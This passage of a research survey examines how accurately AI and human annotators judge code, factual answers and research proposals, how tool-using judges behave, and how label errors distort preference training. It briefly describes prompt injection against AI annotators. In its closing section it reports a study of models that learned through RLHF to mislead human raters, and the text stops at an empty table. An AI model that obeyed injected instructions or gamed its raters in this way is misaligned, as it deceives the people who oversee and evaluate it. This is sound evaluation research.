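Models were still unreliable judges of short programs in 2025. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested eight models on 2,686 Java and Python functions, and even the best, GPT-4-turbo, often misjudged whether a function was correct. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) used harder tasks than earlier benchmarks and found much lower accuracy.

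Current models do far better. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) asked six models from six companies to judge 1,036 short Python and Java programs, many based on the same public problem sets as CodePrefBench. The models could not run the code. When asked for just a verdict, they approved 1.0% of the buggy programs.

They also rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct, but many of these rejections were justified. Farrag investigated the disputed programs and found 79 labelled correct that failed on valid inputs, some only with very large numbers. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs. This figure may be slightly too low, because the search for defects concentrated on programs the models had rejected.

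No people took part, so any comparison with the developers of 2024 has to be indirect. Suppose an annotator judges the two programs in a pair separately, picks the one it approves, and guesses if it gives both the same verdict. Its expected accuracy on pairs is then

1 − (false approval rate + false rejection rate)/2

where the false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that it rejects. With rates of 1.0% and 3.7%, this gives about 98%. With the uncorrected labels it gives 94%. The developers scored 84.9% in CodePrefBench, and the best model at the time 68.9%.

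People have therefore almost certainly lost their lead over models on short functions, although the size of the models' new lead is uncertain. The faulty programs in CodePrefBench were failed attempts by models, while Farrag used other buggy programs that may have been easier to recognise. The problem sets are also old and public, so current models may have been trained on the solutions.

Models differ more in how often they reject correct code than in how often they miss bugs. Before the label correction, they rejected between 1.9% (GLM 5.3 Flash) and 24.8% (GPT-6 Luna) of correct programs. Farrag cites a similar result for chip-design code, where twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct modules, but all except one missed at most 3.5% of faulty ones. A buyer who tests only for missed bugs could therefore choose an annotator that rejects a quarter of correct programs.

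When the models also had to write a critique explaining their verdict and proposing a fix, they rejected 5.9% of correct programs instead of 3.7%, and approved 0.8% of buggy ones. Other models judged that the explanations identified the bug in 99.5% of correct rejections, and 93.1% of the fixes passed the task's tests. If 10 out of 100 programs had bugs, a rater would receive about 15 rejections with critiques, five of them for correct programs. It is therefore worth running the input that supposedly fails before accepting a critique. Applying a fix without testing it is also risky, because 29% of the fixes to correct programs broke them or did not run.

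Wrong labels can badly distort such evaluations. In one of the problem sets that Farrag reused, the released code defined the tests but never ran them, so every program that loaded counted as a pass. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark in *CodeAssay* and changed 9% of its 1,890 correctness labels. Overall accuracy stayed almost the same, but the gap between the best and worst models grew from 11.9 to 23.7 percentage points.

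Models can still miss a bug if the requirement is not written down. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) used sets of five functions with one planted bug each. Claude caught every textbook bug, such as a wrong rule for leap years, in every run. But when recognising the bug required specialist rules that the prompt did not state, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function and the model. All five reviews of one function that interpolated rates objected to an assumption about sorting, overlooked the wrong interpolation method and declared the function correct. Five functions are too few for a reliable average. A rater who doesn't know the field could miss the same kind of bug.

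### Changes written by coding agents

Coding agents are models that read files, run commands and edit code inside an existing project. To judge their changes, a reviewer must also understand the surrounding project. Much of the research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with tests for checking whether a change has solved it.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers review 296 code changes by models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Maintainers are the developers who decide what goes into a project, and these four did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR estimates that they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, for reasons ranging from poor style to a failure to solve the problem.

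This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. With only 47 changes, the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the adjusted score in this example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

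The experiment shows that passing the tests is not enough to satisfy a maintainer, but it doesn't measure how accurate the maintainers were. For example, a maintainer who rejects a working change for its style has not misjudged whether it works. The conditions were also artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic tests and the models had no chance to respond to feedback.

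Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested AI reviewers on the same benchmark. They chose 90 agent-written changes to the Django web framework that had passed the original tests. After stricter tests and a later review of the labels, 55 were labelled wrong and 35 correct. Three Claude models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The models could run code and write their own tests, but could not see the stricter tests.

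| Reviewer | Wrong changes approved, low effort | Wrong changes approved, high effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 2 of 35 | $0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3 of 35 | $0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 4 of 35 | $0.01 |

More effort helped, but even at high effort Opus approved 25 of the 55 wrong changes. Its false approval rate was far above the 1% in Farrag's experiment, partly because the original tests had already removed the obvious failures. A review could still be worth its price. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, as in the Django data, accepting only those that Opus approves at medium effort would raise the share of correct changes from 83% to 91%, for about nine cents per review.

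The actual rate of false approvals may be lower than 45%, because some of the approvals counted as reviewers' mistakes may have been correct. An AI coder judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original problem description may not require what the stricter test checks. It found a clear requirement in only six cases. OpenAI has similarly said that tests in such benchmarks can be written for one particular solution and reject others that work equally well.

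An AI annotator may also remember the official fixes for public code. Given only the problem description, Opus reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes that it could not have copied from the description. It approved 71% of the wrong changes in reviews where it seemed to rely on memory of the official fix, compared with 46% in other reviews. Harder problems might explain this difference, but a buyer testing an AI annotator should still use recent or private code.

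A test result can also go out of date when the coding agent improves. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had three models judge 35 agents' changes for the same 250 problems. The judges approved more of the failed changes from stronger agents than from weaker ones, even after Li allowed for differences between problems. Li found the same pattern in eight further agent configurations.

Such a shift can make an agent appear to improve when it has not. If a share p of changes really succeed, and the judge approves a share t of the successes and f of the failures, then

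judged success rate = f + (t − f) × p

In an invented example, two versions of an agent both succeed on 50% of problems, and the judge approves 90% of the successes. If the judge approves 20% of the old version's failures, that version's judged success rate is 55%. If the new version's failures are more convincing and the judge approves 30% of them, its judged rate is 60%. Correcting the new figure with the judge's old error rates gives (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 57%, which increases the apparent gain from five points to seven. Li recommends a new set of known answers for the versions being compared.

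Project records show which changes maintainers merged, but merging isn't a reliable sign of correctness. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that maintainers eventually merged 83.8% of 567 changes made with Claude Code, and that 54.9% of the merged changes went in without further modification. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), an analysis of 717 changes by agents, points out that maintainers may reject a change for reasons unrelated to the code, or repair it themselves before merging it. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' proposed changes have no record of human review.

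None of these studies shows whether people or models judge larger changes more accurately. METR had no known correct answers to check its maintainers against, and Shen and colleagues tested only models. *ProjDevBench* (2026) compared experts and an AI on whole projects, and the AI's verdicts on whether a project broke explicit rules matched the experts' majority vote 85% of the time. But it treated the experts as correct, so the AI could not have scored higher than they did. A fair test would give people and models the same changes and score both using labels that someone had checked against the written requirements.

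### Trials of AI-assisted review

Most of the recent trials of AI assistance in software companies have measured time and opinions, not missed bugs. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened reviews by 23%.

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in late 2024 in which reviews took longer when reviewers saw fixes suggested by AI, apparently because they felt they had to check each one. In a second trial, the programmers who wrote the code saw the fixes, but reviewers saw them only if they opened them, and reviews took no longer than usual.

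Developers may like AI help with code review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports an experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred a ready-made AI review to a tool they could question on demand, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But AI-written code may take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code.

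Raters who review code faster with an AI critique may be just as thorough, or they may be trusting the critique too much. To find out, a buyer could give assisted and unassisted raters the same set of programs, some with planted bugs and some without. The critique should miss some of the planted bugs, to test whether raters stop looking once they have a list of problems. It should also report invented bugs in some of the correct programs, to test whether raters accept false alarms.

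### When to read, test or demand a proof

Reading code is a good way to judge what tests can't settle, such as whether the code is clear, fits the rest of a project and does what the user meant. It can also reveal security flaws that ordinary use would never trigger, if the reviewer knows what to look for. The instructions should therefore name the problem. When Liu and colleagues removed the criterion from the prompt, the security scores of two of their trained models fell by 13 and 18 points. Naming the problem may not be enough for human reviewers, and a security specialist is the safer choice.

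If the correct output is known, it makes sense to run tests before reading the code. It is also better to measure speed than to judge it, since developers who compared two programs by eye picked the slower one in a fifth of the pairs. The simplest way to test a pair of programs is to run both on the same inputs. If their outputs differ, at least one is wrong, unless the request allows several answers.

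Passing many tests limits how common a fault can be but doesn't rule it out. If a program passes t random tests, then with 95% confidence the share of inputs that trigger a fault is below about 3/t. (The chance of passing all t tests is (1 − q)^t, where q is that share, and this drops to 5% when q is close to 3/t.) After 300 random tests without a failure, a fault should affect no more than about 1% of inputs. That may be good enough for a tool that tidies up room bookings, but not where security matters, because an attacker will search for an input that fails. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* also shows how much a fixed set of tests can miss. Shen and colleagues found that stricter tests rejected 18.6% of the agents' changes that had passed the original tests.

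A proof can cover every possible input to a program. Someone first writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do. A person or a model then writes a mathematical argument that the program always meets the specification, and a proof checker verifies each step. Anyone relying on the proof has to trust the checker and the specification, but not whoever wrote the proof.

For the booking program, a specification could require that a moment is booked in the output exactly when it is booked in the input. Program A doesn't meet this requirement because it drops booked hours when a short booking lies inside a long one. Any attempt to prove that it does would fail, even if the program had passed every test.

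A proof replaces a review only for the properties it covers. A proof that a program never crashes on inputs up to a set size doesn't rule out a crash on a larger input or a wrong answer on a small one. For most preference pairs, a proof would take more work than the label is worth. Proofs make more sense for code that many people will rely on, or where a single bad input could do serious damage.

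People still have to check the specification, which can be wrong or incomplete. A program that returned the list of bookings unchanged would meet the requirement above without merging anything, so the specification also has to require that no bookings in the output overlap. Someone also has to decide whether bookings from 9 to 10 and from 10 to 11 should be merged, because the user didn't specify.

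## AI annotators with web search and code execution, and where they still fail

An AI annotator without tools judges a response using only its text and what the model learned in training. It can't look up a date or run a program on a test case. In July 2025, Findeis and colleagues at Apple and the University of Cambridge released an annotator for preference pairs that can do both. The tools raised accuracy a lot on some kinds of pairs, made little difference on others, and lowered it on a few.

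### How the annotator works

A language model first reads each response and answers questions about it, such as whether it contains facts that a web search could check and whether running code would help. The answers determine which of three tools to use: a fact checker, a code runner or a mathematics checker. If no tool suits either response, an ordinary AI annotator gives the verdict. If tools suit only one of the two, the system chooses at random between using the tools and using the ordinary annotator.

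The fact checker follows the same steps as SAFE, Google DeepMind's search-based annotator, except that it keeps facts SAFE would discard as irrelevant. By default it runs up to three searches per fact. The code runner writes tests for a program, executes them and reports its final conclusion. The mathematics checker is the same code runner with different instructions. Finally, a language model receives both responses and the tools' findings, gives a short reason and picks one of the responses.

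The two answers on the Panama Canal both read like encyclopedia pages, so the fact checker would run on each. It would extract Answer A's claim that the canal opened in 1916, find pages that give 1914, and mark the claim with a red cross. The claim that Panama took full control in 1997 should also get a red cross. If all the other facts in both answers get green ticks, the last step compares Answer A, with two crosses, to Answer B, with none, and Answer A's better prose should matter much less.

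The result is unlikely to be so clear. Findeis (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence* includes the study, warns that the fact checker may make more errors than the other tools because it makes so many separate judgements. Suppose each canal answer contains 40 facts, and the checker catches both false dates in Answer A but also wrongly puts a cross against one true fact in 20. On average, Answer A then gets about four crosses and Answer B gets two. If the mistakes are independent, Answer B gets at least as many crosses as Answer A about 23% of the time. The model in the last step would then have to work out which crosses are mistakes.

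Checking two such answers could take 240 searches. Zhao and colleagues measured SAFE's cost at $0.49 per answer, so a pair would cost about $1. That is a hundred times the price of a plain AI label and as much as the cheapest human label. DeepFact's more thorough verifier costs $1.16 per claim and would cost more than $90.

### Results on long factual answers

To test the system on facts, Findeis and colleagues took 100 prompts from LongFact and had GPT-4o mini write two answers to each. They planted one to three errors by hand in one answer, such as a wrong name, number or date, and corrected any obvious errors they noticed in the other. In one pair, the worse answer gives the Leaning Tower of Pisa nine storeys and mentions sabotage as a possible cause of its lean.

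The table shows how often annotators chose the right response in this test and two others. The simple prompt just asks the model which response is better. The detailed prompt, from an existing annotator called ArenaHard, also has the model write its own answer for comparison.

| Test | Annotator | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact pairs | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
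| LongFact pairs | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition code | GPT-3.5-Turbo, simple prompt | 31% | 71% |
| Competition code | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

On LongFact, a better prompt alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 15 points, and adding tools raised it by only two more, or two pairs out of 100. The two GPT-4o results with tools are almost identical because the researchers used the same tool runs and final judgements for both. The original prompt affected only the roughly 2% of pairs that went back to the ordinary annotator.

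Three crowd raters also judged every pair. On average, they called 18% of pairs a tie, and 76.8% of their other labels matched the known answers, so they chose the right answer in about 63% of all pairs and the wrong one in about 19%. Their score would be 72% if each tie earned half a point. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue lowered the raters' accuracy, but they did not test this. GPT-4o with tools did better than the raters on both measures, though its lead is only about four points when ties are excluded.

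These answers were much easier to check than the canal histories. Most prompts asked for five sentences and the rest for eight, so a single planted error affected a large part of the answer. The planted errors were also the kind that a search can check. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how well annotators catch errors of emphasis or interpretation, or two false dates among forty sentences.

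### Competition code and mathematics

For code, the researchers used 310 difficult programming competition problems. Each pair contained a correct human-written solution and a failed attempt by GPT-4. Annotators without tools chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, so something about the incorrect programs must have led the annotators to prefer them.

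Findeis and colleagues suspect that the annotators, which were all GPT models, favoured code that resembled their own. As with the correctness pairs in CodePrefBench, a low score could mean that the annotator can't find bugs, that it favours the model's style, or both.

The tools clearly overcame this preference, but the improvement of 34 to 40 points probably overstates how much they help with finding bugs. An annotator that had no style preference and couldn't find bugs would have scored 50%, so 72% is 22 points above chance. The annotator with tools still chose the broken program in more than a quarter of the pairs. A code runner finds only the bugs that its tests trigger, so it could easily miss the fault in the room-booking Program A.

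Tools had mixed results in mathematics. On RewardMATH, a set of 483 problems, they helped with both prompts. On 116 school-level word problems that GPT-4o had previously got wrong, they improved some annotators but not all. The annotators with tools scored around 56% on these problems, and the annotator with the detailed prompt and no tools scored higher than any of them.

One of these problems shows why running code may not help. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses, and the question is how many years it will take before the owner starts earning money. The wrong response divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12. The official answer is 13, because the owner only breaks even in year 12. A calculator confirms the arithmetic in both responses because the mistake is in reading the question. The researchers had chosen problems that GPT-4o failed, so an annotator built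 on GPT-4o may well have misread many of them in the same way.

### When tools lower accuracy

GPT-4-class annotators scored above 97% on short, easy programming tasks without tools and up to nine points lower with them. With accuracy already that high, tools could add at most three points but could overturn many correct verdicts. Findeis and colleagues think errors in the code-running process may partly explain the drop. Tools slightly improved results on short factual answers.

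All these models are old, and newer ones need less help with easy code. In Farrag's experiment, six current models that didn't run any code approved only 1% of buggy short programs. A code runner can now help very little with such programs, so it makes more sense to save it for larger or harder ones.

The researchers also tried the annotator on 1,554 general chat and safety pairs, which none of the tools was designed for. It correctly reverted to the ordinary annotator on 74% of them, and accuracy dropped by no more than about two points. They then inspected 30 of the pairs where it had used a tool and chosen wrongly. In nine, it had picked an unsuitable tool. For example, it fact-checked two responses to a dangerous request and preferred the more accurate one to the one that correctly refused. In 18, the ordinary annotator was also wrong, so the tool had failed to fix an existing weakness.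 Six pairs had both problems, and nine had neither but went wrong in various other ways.

None of these 30 pairs came from the tests on long factual answers or competition code, so they can't explain the annotator's mistakes there. But they support Findeis's recommendation to remove any tool that doesn't suit the material.

Without the fixed sequence of steps, GPT-4o did no better with web search and a code runner than it did with no tools. With the detailed prompt, it also often failed to give its verdict in the required format. The researchers had already found looser designs unreliable during development.

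### Judges that choose their own checks

As models improved, developers gave AI judges more freedom in how they use tools. Researchers call these systems agentic judges. The judge in *OpenReward* (2025) compares two long, knowledge-heavy answers by choosing one tool at a time, using each result to choose the next, until it is ready to decide. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced TIR-Judge, a judge trained with reinforcement learning to write Python code, run it and use the output as it reasons.

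Agentic judges do not always outperform models that judge without tools. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared five small agentic judges with three reasoning models of similar size that judge without tools, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On RM-Bench, where the correct and incorrect responses differ subtly and their style varies, the agentic judge TIR-Judge scored 83.7%, the three models without tools scored 70% to 74%, and the other four agentic judges scored 50% to 67%. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers, TIR-Judge scored 66.7%, about the same as the models without tools, and the other four agentic judges scored 45% to 52%.

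The results conflict even for code, where running a program should help most. TIR-Judge led the best model without tools by 12 points on the code in RM-Bench but trailed it by about one point on the code in JudgeBench. The judges also differ in their underlying models and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tools. Some of the five work mainly by splitting the evaluation among several models rather than by looking anything up.

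*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by running the same models with and without tools. The models judged whether an AI agent had succeeded at a task, such as finding films that met certain conditions, reorganising files or editing a spreadsheet. All the judges saw a record of what the agent did, and those with tools could also search the web, open the files and inspect the result.

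The researchers scored judges with F1, which combines the share of approvals that were right with the share of successes that the judge approved. Tools raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so a stronger model can make up for much of this difference.

F1 doesn't count correctly rejected failures, so a judge can score well by approving too much. The published error rates for the file tasks imply 58 successes and 71 failures. A judge that approved all 129 would have had an F1 of 62, slightly higher than either GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek without tools. The next table gives the error rates for three kinds of task. "Deep search" means questions that take several steps of research.

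| Judge and task | Failures approved, no tools | Failures approved, with tools | Successes rejected, no tools | Successes rejected, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, deep search | 39% | 37% | 38% | 28% |
| GPT-5 mini, files | 42% | 38% | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5 mini, spreadsheets | 37% | 9% | 35% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, deep search | 21% | 36% | 49% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, files | 50% | 49% | 30% | 9% |
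| DeepSeek-V3.2, spreadsheets | 33% | 19% | 28% | 21% |

For deep search and files, the tools mostly helped the judges recognise successes. They did much less to reduce false approvals, and DeepSeek's false approval rate on deep search rose by 15 points. Tools reduced both kinds of error on spreadsheets, but there were only 38 spreadsheet records. The false approval rates are more useful than the 13-point gain in F1 for choosing an annotator to catch errors.

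Most of the remaining mistakes happened after the judge had used a tool. Shi and colleagues classified DeepSeek's failures and found that it misread the results in 40% to 67% of them, depending on the task, and reasoned incorrectly from correct evidence in another 11% to 54%. The judge seldom picked the wrong tool. In one case, an agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder, but it left one copy of each in the old folder. The judge found the remaining copies, considered whether "all" included them, and approved the work as a defensible interpretation, but the official label was failure. A human rater might have agreed with the judge, because the request is ambiguous and inspecting the files further would not have clarified it.

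More reasoning effort didn't reliably help. GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. The software around the model also mattered. In a different framework, the same model with tools scored 51 on one kind of search task, 10 points lower than without tools. A good model with a search engine isn't necessarily a good annotator, so buyers have to test the complete system.

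A reference solution may help AI annotators more than a tool does. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), AI agents rated code that other agents had written to convert neuroscience data. Their ratings had a correlation of about 0.25 with a human evaluator's, compared with 0.61 between that evaluator and a second human. Giving the AI raters a human-written solution raised their correlation with the evaluator to about 0.50. But two AI raters with the solution agreed more closely with each other (0.73) than with either human, so they seem to have applied a standard of their own.

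Tools also add expense, delay and risk. Shi et al. ran their full comparison on only two models because agentic judging was so much more expensive. You et al. point out that delays add up when each check depends on the one before. They also warn of prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains hidden instructions to the model that reads it. A human rater would probably ignore an instruction on a website to prefer Answer A, but an AI annotator might follow it.

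### Length, order and self-preference

Tools provide evidence, but a language model still makes the final choice and can be biased. Findeis and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found three common biases. AI annotators tended to choose longer responses, their verdicts could change with the order of the two responses, and they favoured text similar to their own output.

Order bias is the easiest to detect because the buyer can run every pair twice, with the responses swapped. Suppose an annotator knows which response is better in a share k of pairs and otherwise picks whichever comes first. If the order is random, its accuracy is

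k + (1 − k)/2

and swapping the responses reverses its verdict on a share 1 − k of pairs. An annotator of this kind with 80% accuracy has a k of 60%, so it would reverse its verdict on 40% of pairs. Running both orders doubles the price, but it identifies the pairs on which the annotator was only guessing, and these can go to human raters.

Length bias is harder to separate from quality, since a longer answer may be more complete. Findeis and colleagues cite a version of the AlpacaEval annotator that estimates how much length affects the verdicts and corrects for it. A buyer who already knows which response in each pair is correct could also pad the wrong one with true but unnecessary sentences and count how many verdicts change.

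The competition-code results are consistent with a strong self-preference, but a recent test found no evidence of it. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) uses an AI judge to grade financial spreadsheets built by AI agents against a long list of specific criteria. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, an agent that ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 11.28 points lower than one that ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If each judge had favoured its own company's model, the gap should have been smaller with a Fable model as the judge. It was 11.58 points, and the 0.30-point increase, measured over 303 attempts, was not statistically significant.

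The two results may differ because judgments based on specific criteria depend less on taste than a general choice of the better program. The models were also about two years apart, and one test of spreadsheets can't show how newer models judge essays or code. The stronger judge in *MBABench-2.0* was stricter overall, so scores from different judges aren't comparable even if the ranking stays the same.

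The form of a response can also affect how well an annotator judges it. In *CodeJudgeBench*, AI judges did significantly worse when the researchers removed comments from the programs, and on average they did best with the full response, including any text around the code. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite for two models they trained themselves. A comment can tell the judge what a line is supposed to do, or it can make a faulty line look right. It is safest to test an annotator on responses in the form it will receive in use.

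### Questions that no tool can settle

No search result or test can show which of two research plans is more promising. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could make this judgement about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The final set has 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

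The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal the researchers preferred 60% of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Almost all the other models were statistically close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would match the labels 77% of the time.

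The 77% measures agreement, because nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research. It is also a rough estimate, because the researchers simulated each choice by drawing one score for each proposal, and the two scores could come from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Fable 5 was right more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions. If those 74 were part of the full set, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question. This is similar to the problem with polished factual answers, because a proposal can fit the request perfectly and still be a poor idea.

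A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and apparently had no web search. A search could reveal that someone has already tried an idea. More time and better tools might raise the scores of both people and models, but the AJ-Bench failures suggest that a model with the right evidence can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

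The study also tested a way to improve human labels. Four researchers independently scored the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions. Afterwards, it was 68% for the labels in which researchers had strong confidence. Some disagreements had simple causes, such as someone misreading a proposal. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's scores with those of the other pair, so one partner giving in to the other can't fully explain the increase. Part of it may come from the confidence filter, which probably removed many of the hardest proposals.

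## What wrong labels do to preference datasets and trained models, and how to find them

Any large preference dataset contains some wrong labels. How much harm they do depends mainly on whether the mistakes are random or favour a particular kind of response.

### Random errors

Suppose careful annotators would prefer response A to response B with probability p, but each label has a chance e of ending up reversed, for example because a tired rater clicks the wrong button. Response A then wins a label in two ways: the rater prefers A and records it correctly, or prefers B and records it wrongly. Together these give

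share of labels for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 90% and the flip rate e is 25%, A wins 70% of the labels. A reward model that matches those labels gives A a lead of 0.85 points, compared with 2.20 without the flips. A still comes first, as it would at any flip rate below 50%.

Randomly flipping 25% of labels moves the observed share favoring a response halfway to 50%, so in a close comparison the developer needs about four times as many labels to tell which response is better. Majority votes also help. If three independent raters each have a 70% chance of choosing response A, the majority chooses it 78% of the time.

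Real flip rates vary from pair to pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer response A in each of two pairs, but the flip rate is 5% for an easy prompt and 40% for a hard one. A then wins 86% of the labels on the easy prompt and 58% on the hard one. The reward model still learns to rank A first in both pairs, but it learns only a slight preference for A on the hard prompt.

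A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation that replaces the ordinary loss L with

[(1 − e) × L(chosen, rejected) − e × L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2e)

At a flip rate of 25%, the corrected loss is 1.5 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.5 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over many labels, the effects of the flips cancel out, leaving the loss that clean labels would have produced. The formula doesn't work at a flip rate of 50% because the labels then carry no information. According to the guide, most real datasets have flip rates of 5% to 20%.

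Other estimates vary far more. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates the share of noisy labels in four widely used public datasets: 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. If 48% of labels really were flipped at random, a preference that everyone shared would appear as a 52 to 48 split. But preference labels can't be checked against a correct answer, so these estimates may partly reflect differences in taste. A single percentage also doesn't show whether the errors favour a particular kind of response.

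### Errors that favour polished responses

Now suppose one response is correct and the other is polished but flawed, like the two histories of the Panama Canal. A rater notices the flaw with probability d and then picks the correct response. A rater who misses it picks the polished response with probability q. The correct response therefore wins a share of

d + (1 − d)(1 − q)

If 30% of raters notice the flaw and 80% of the others pick the polished response, the correct one wins 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20, or 44% of the labels. A reward model that matches these labels scores the flawed response higher. To reach 50%, the share of raters who notice the flaw has to be

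d = 1 − 0.5/q

which is 37.5% in this example. The next table gives the break-even point for other values, and the share of labels that the correct response wins.

| Raters who pick polish if they miss the flaw (q) | Break-even d | Correct wins if 10% notice | If 30% notice | If 50% notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 46% | 58% | 70% |
| 80% | 38% | 28% | 44% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

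A 10% chance of noticing the flaw is realistic for a rushed job, such as judging two forty-sentence answers in ten minutes.

Adding raters makes labels less accurate when each rater is wrong more often than right. If each of three raters has a 44% chance of choosing the correct response, their majority chooses it 41% of the time. With 101 such raters, the majority chooses it 11% of the time. Correcting for random flips also increases the error. A developer who observes 44% and assumes a 25% flip rate would estimate the true preference at (0.44 − 0.25)/0.50, or 38%.

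The reward model may still learn to reward accuracy somewhat, because in other pairs the polished response is also the correct one. But it can reward accuracy only as far as it can detect it, and a small reward model that hasn't learned when the canal opened can still detect good prose.

Consistent errors do little harm if they don't favour any particular kind of response. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, a predecessor of the NVIDIA dataset, after adding either random noise or systematic shifts to its ratings. With shifted ratings, average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for unaltered ratings. Random noise lowered accuracy gradually. The shifts probably did little damage because they were unrelated to what the responses contained. Errors that favour polished responses could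 do more harm, because a reward model can easily learn to recognise polish.

Researchers often test correction methods on random flips, which are easier to correct than errors that annotators share. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for instance, swapped the chosen and rejected responses at random in up to 30% of pairs. It started from the dataset's original labels, so even the version with no added flips contained any mistakes already in them. A method that does well on this test might do nothing about wrong labels that result from a shared preference for well-written but incorrect responses.

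### Training a model to win approval

Reinforcement learning can amplify a flaw in the reward, because it makes any kind of response that scores well more common. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training makes a model's errors harder for people to catch.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. People who had read the passage without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the other task, the model wrote a Python solution to a competition problem. The solution counted as correct if it passed all the official tests, an average of 34 per problem.

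The researchers started with two models of about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They trained both to imitate good examples, then applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards. For reading, one of the two reward models had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena.

No large dataset of human verdicts existed for the programming task, so the researchers watched how raters worked in a pilot. Raters wrote 2.4 tests per program on average, all with simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This rule correlated more strongly with the raters' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49), and almost as strongly as two raters' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

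People then judged the models' output on 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the models produced it before or after reinforcement learning. On the reading task, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per question and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. In the table, "before" and "after" refer to the reinforcement learning.

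| Task and reward | Rise in approval | False approval rate, before | False approval rate, after | Raters' errors, before | Raters' errors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
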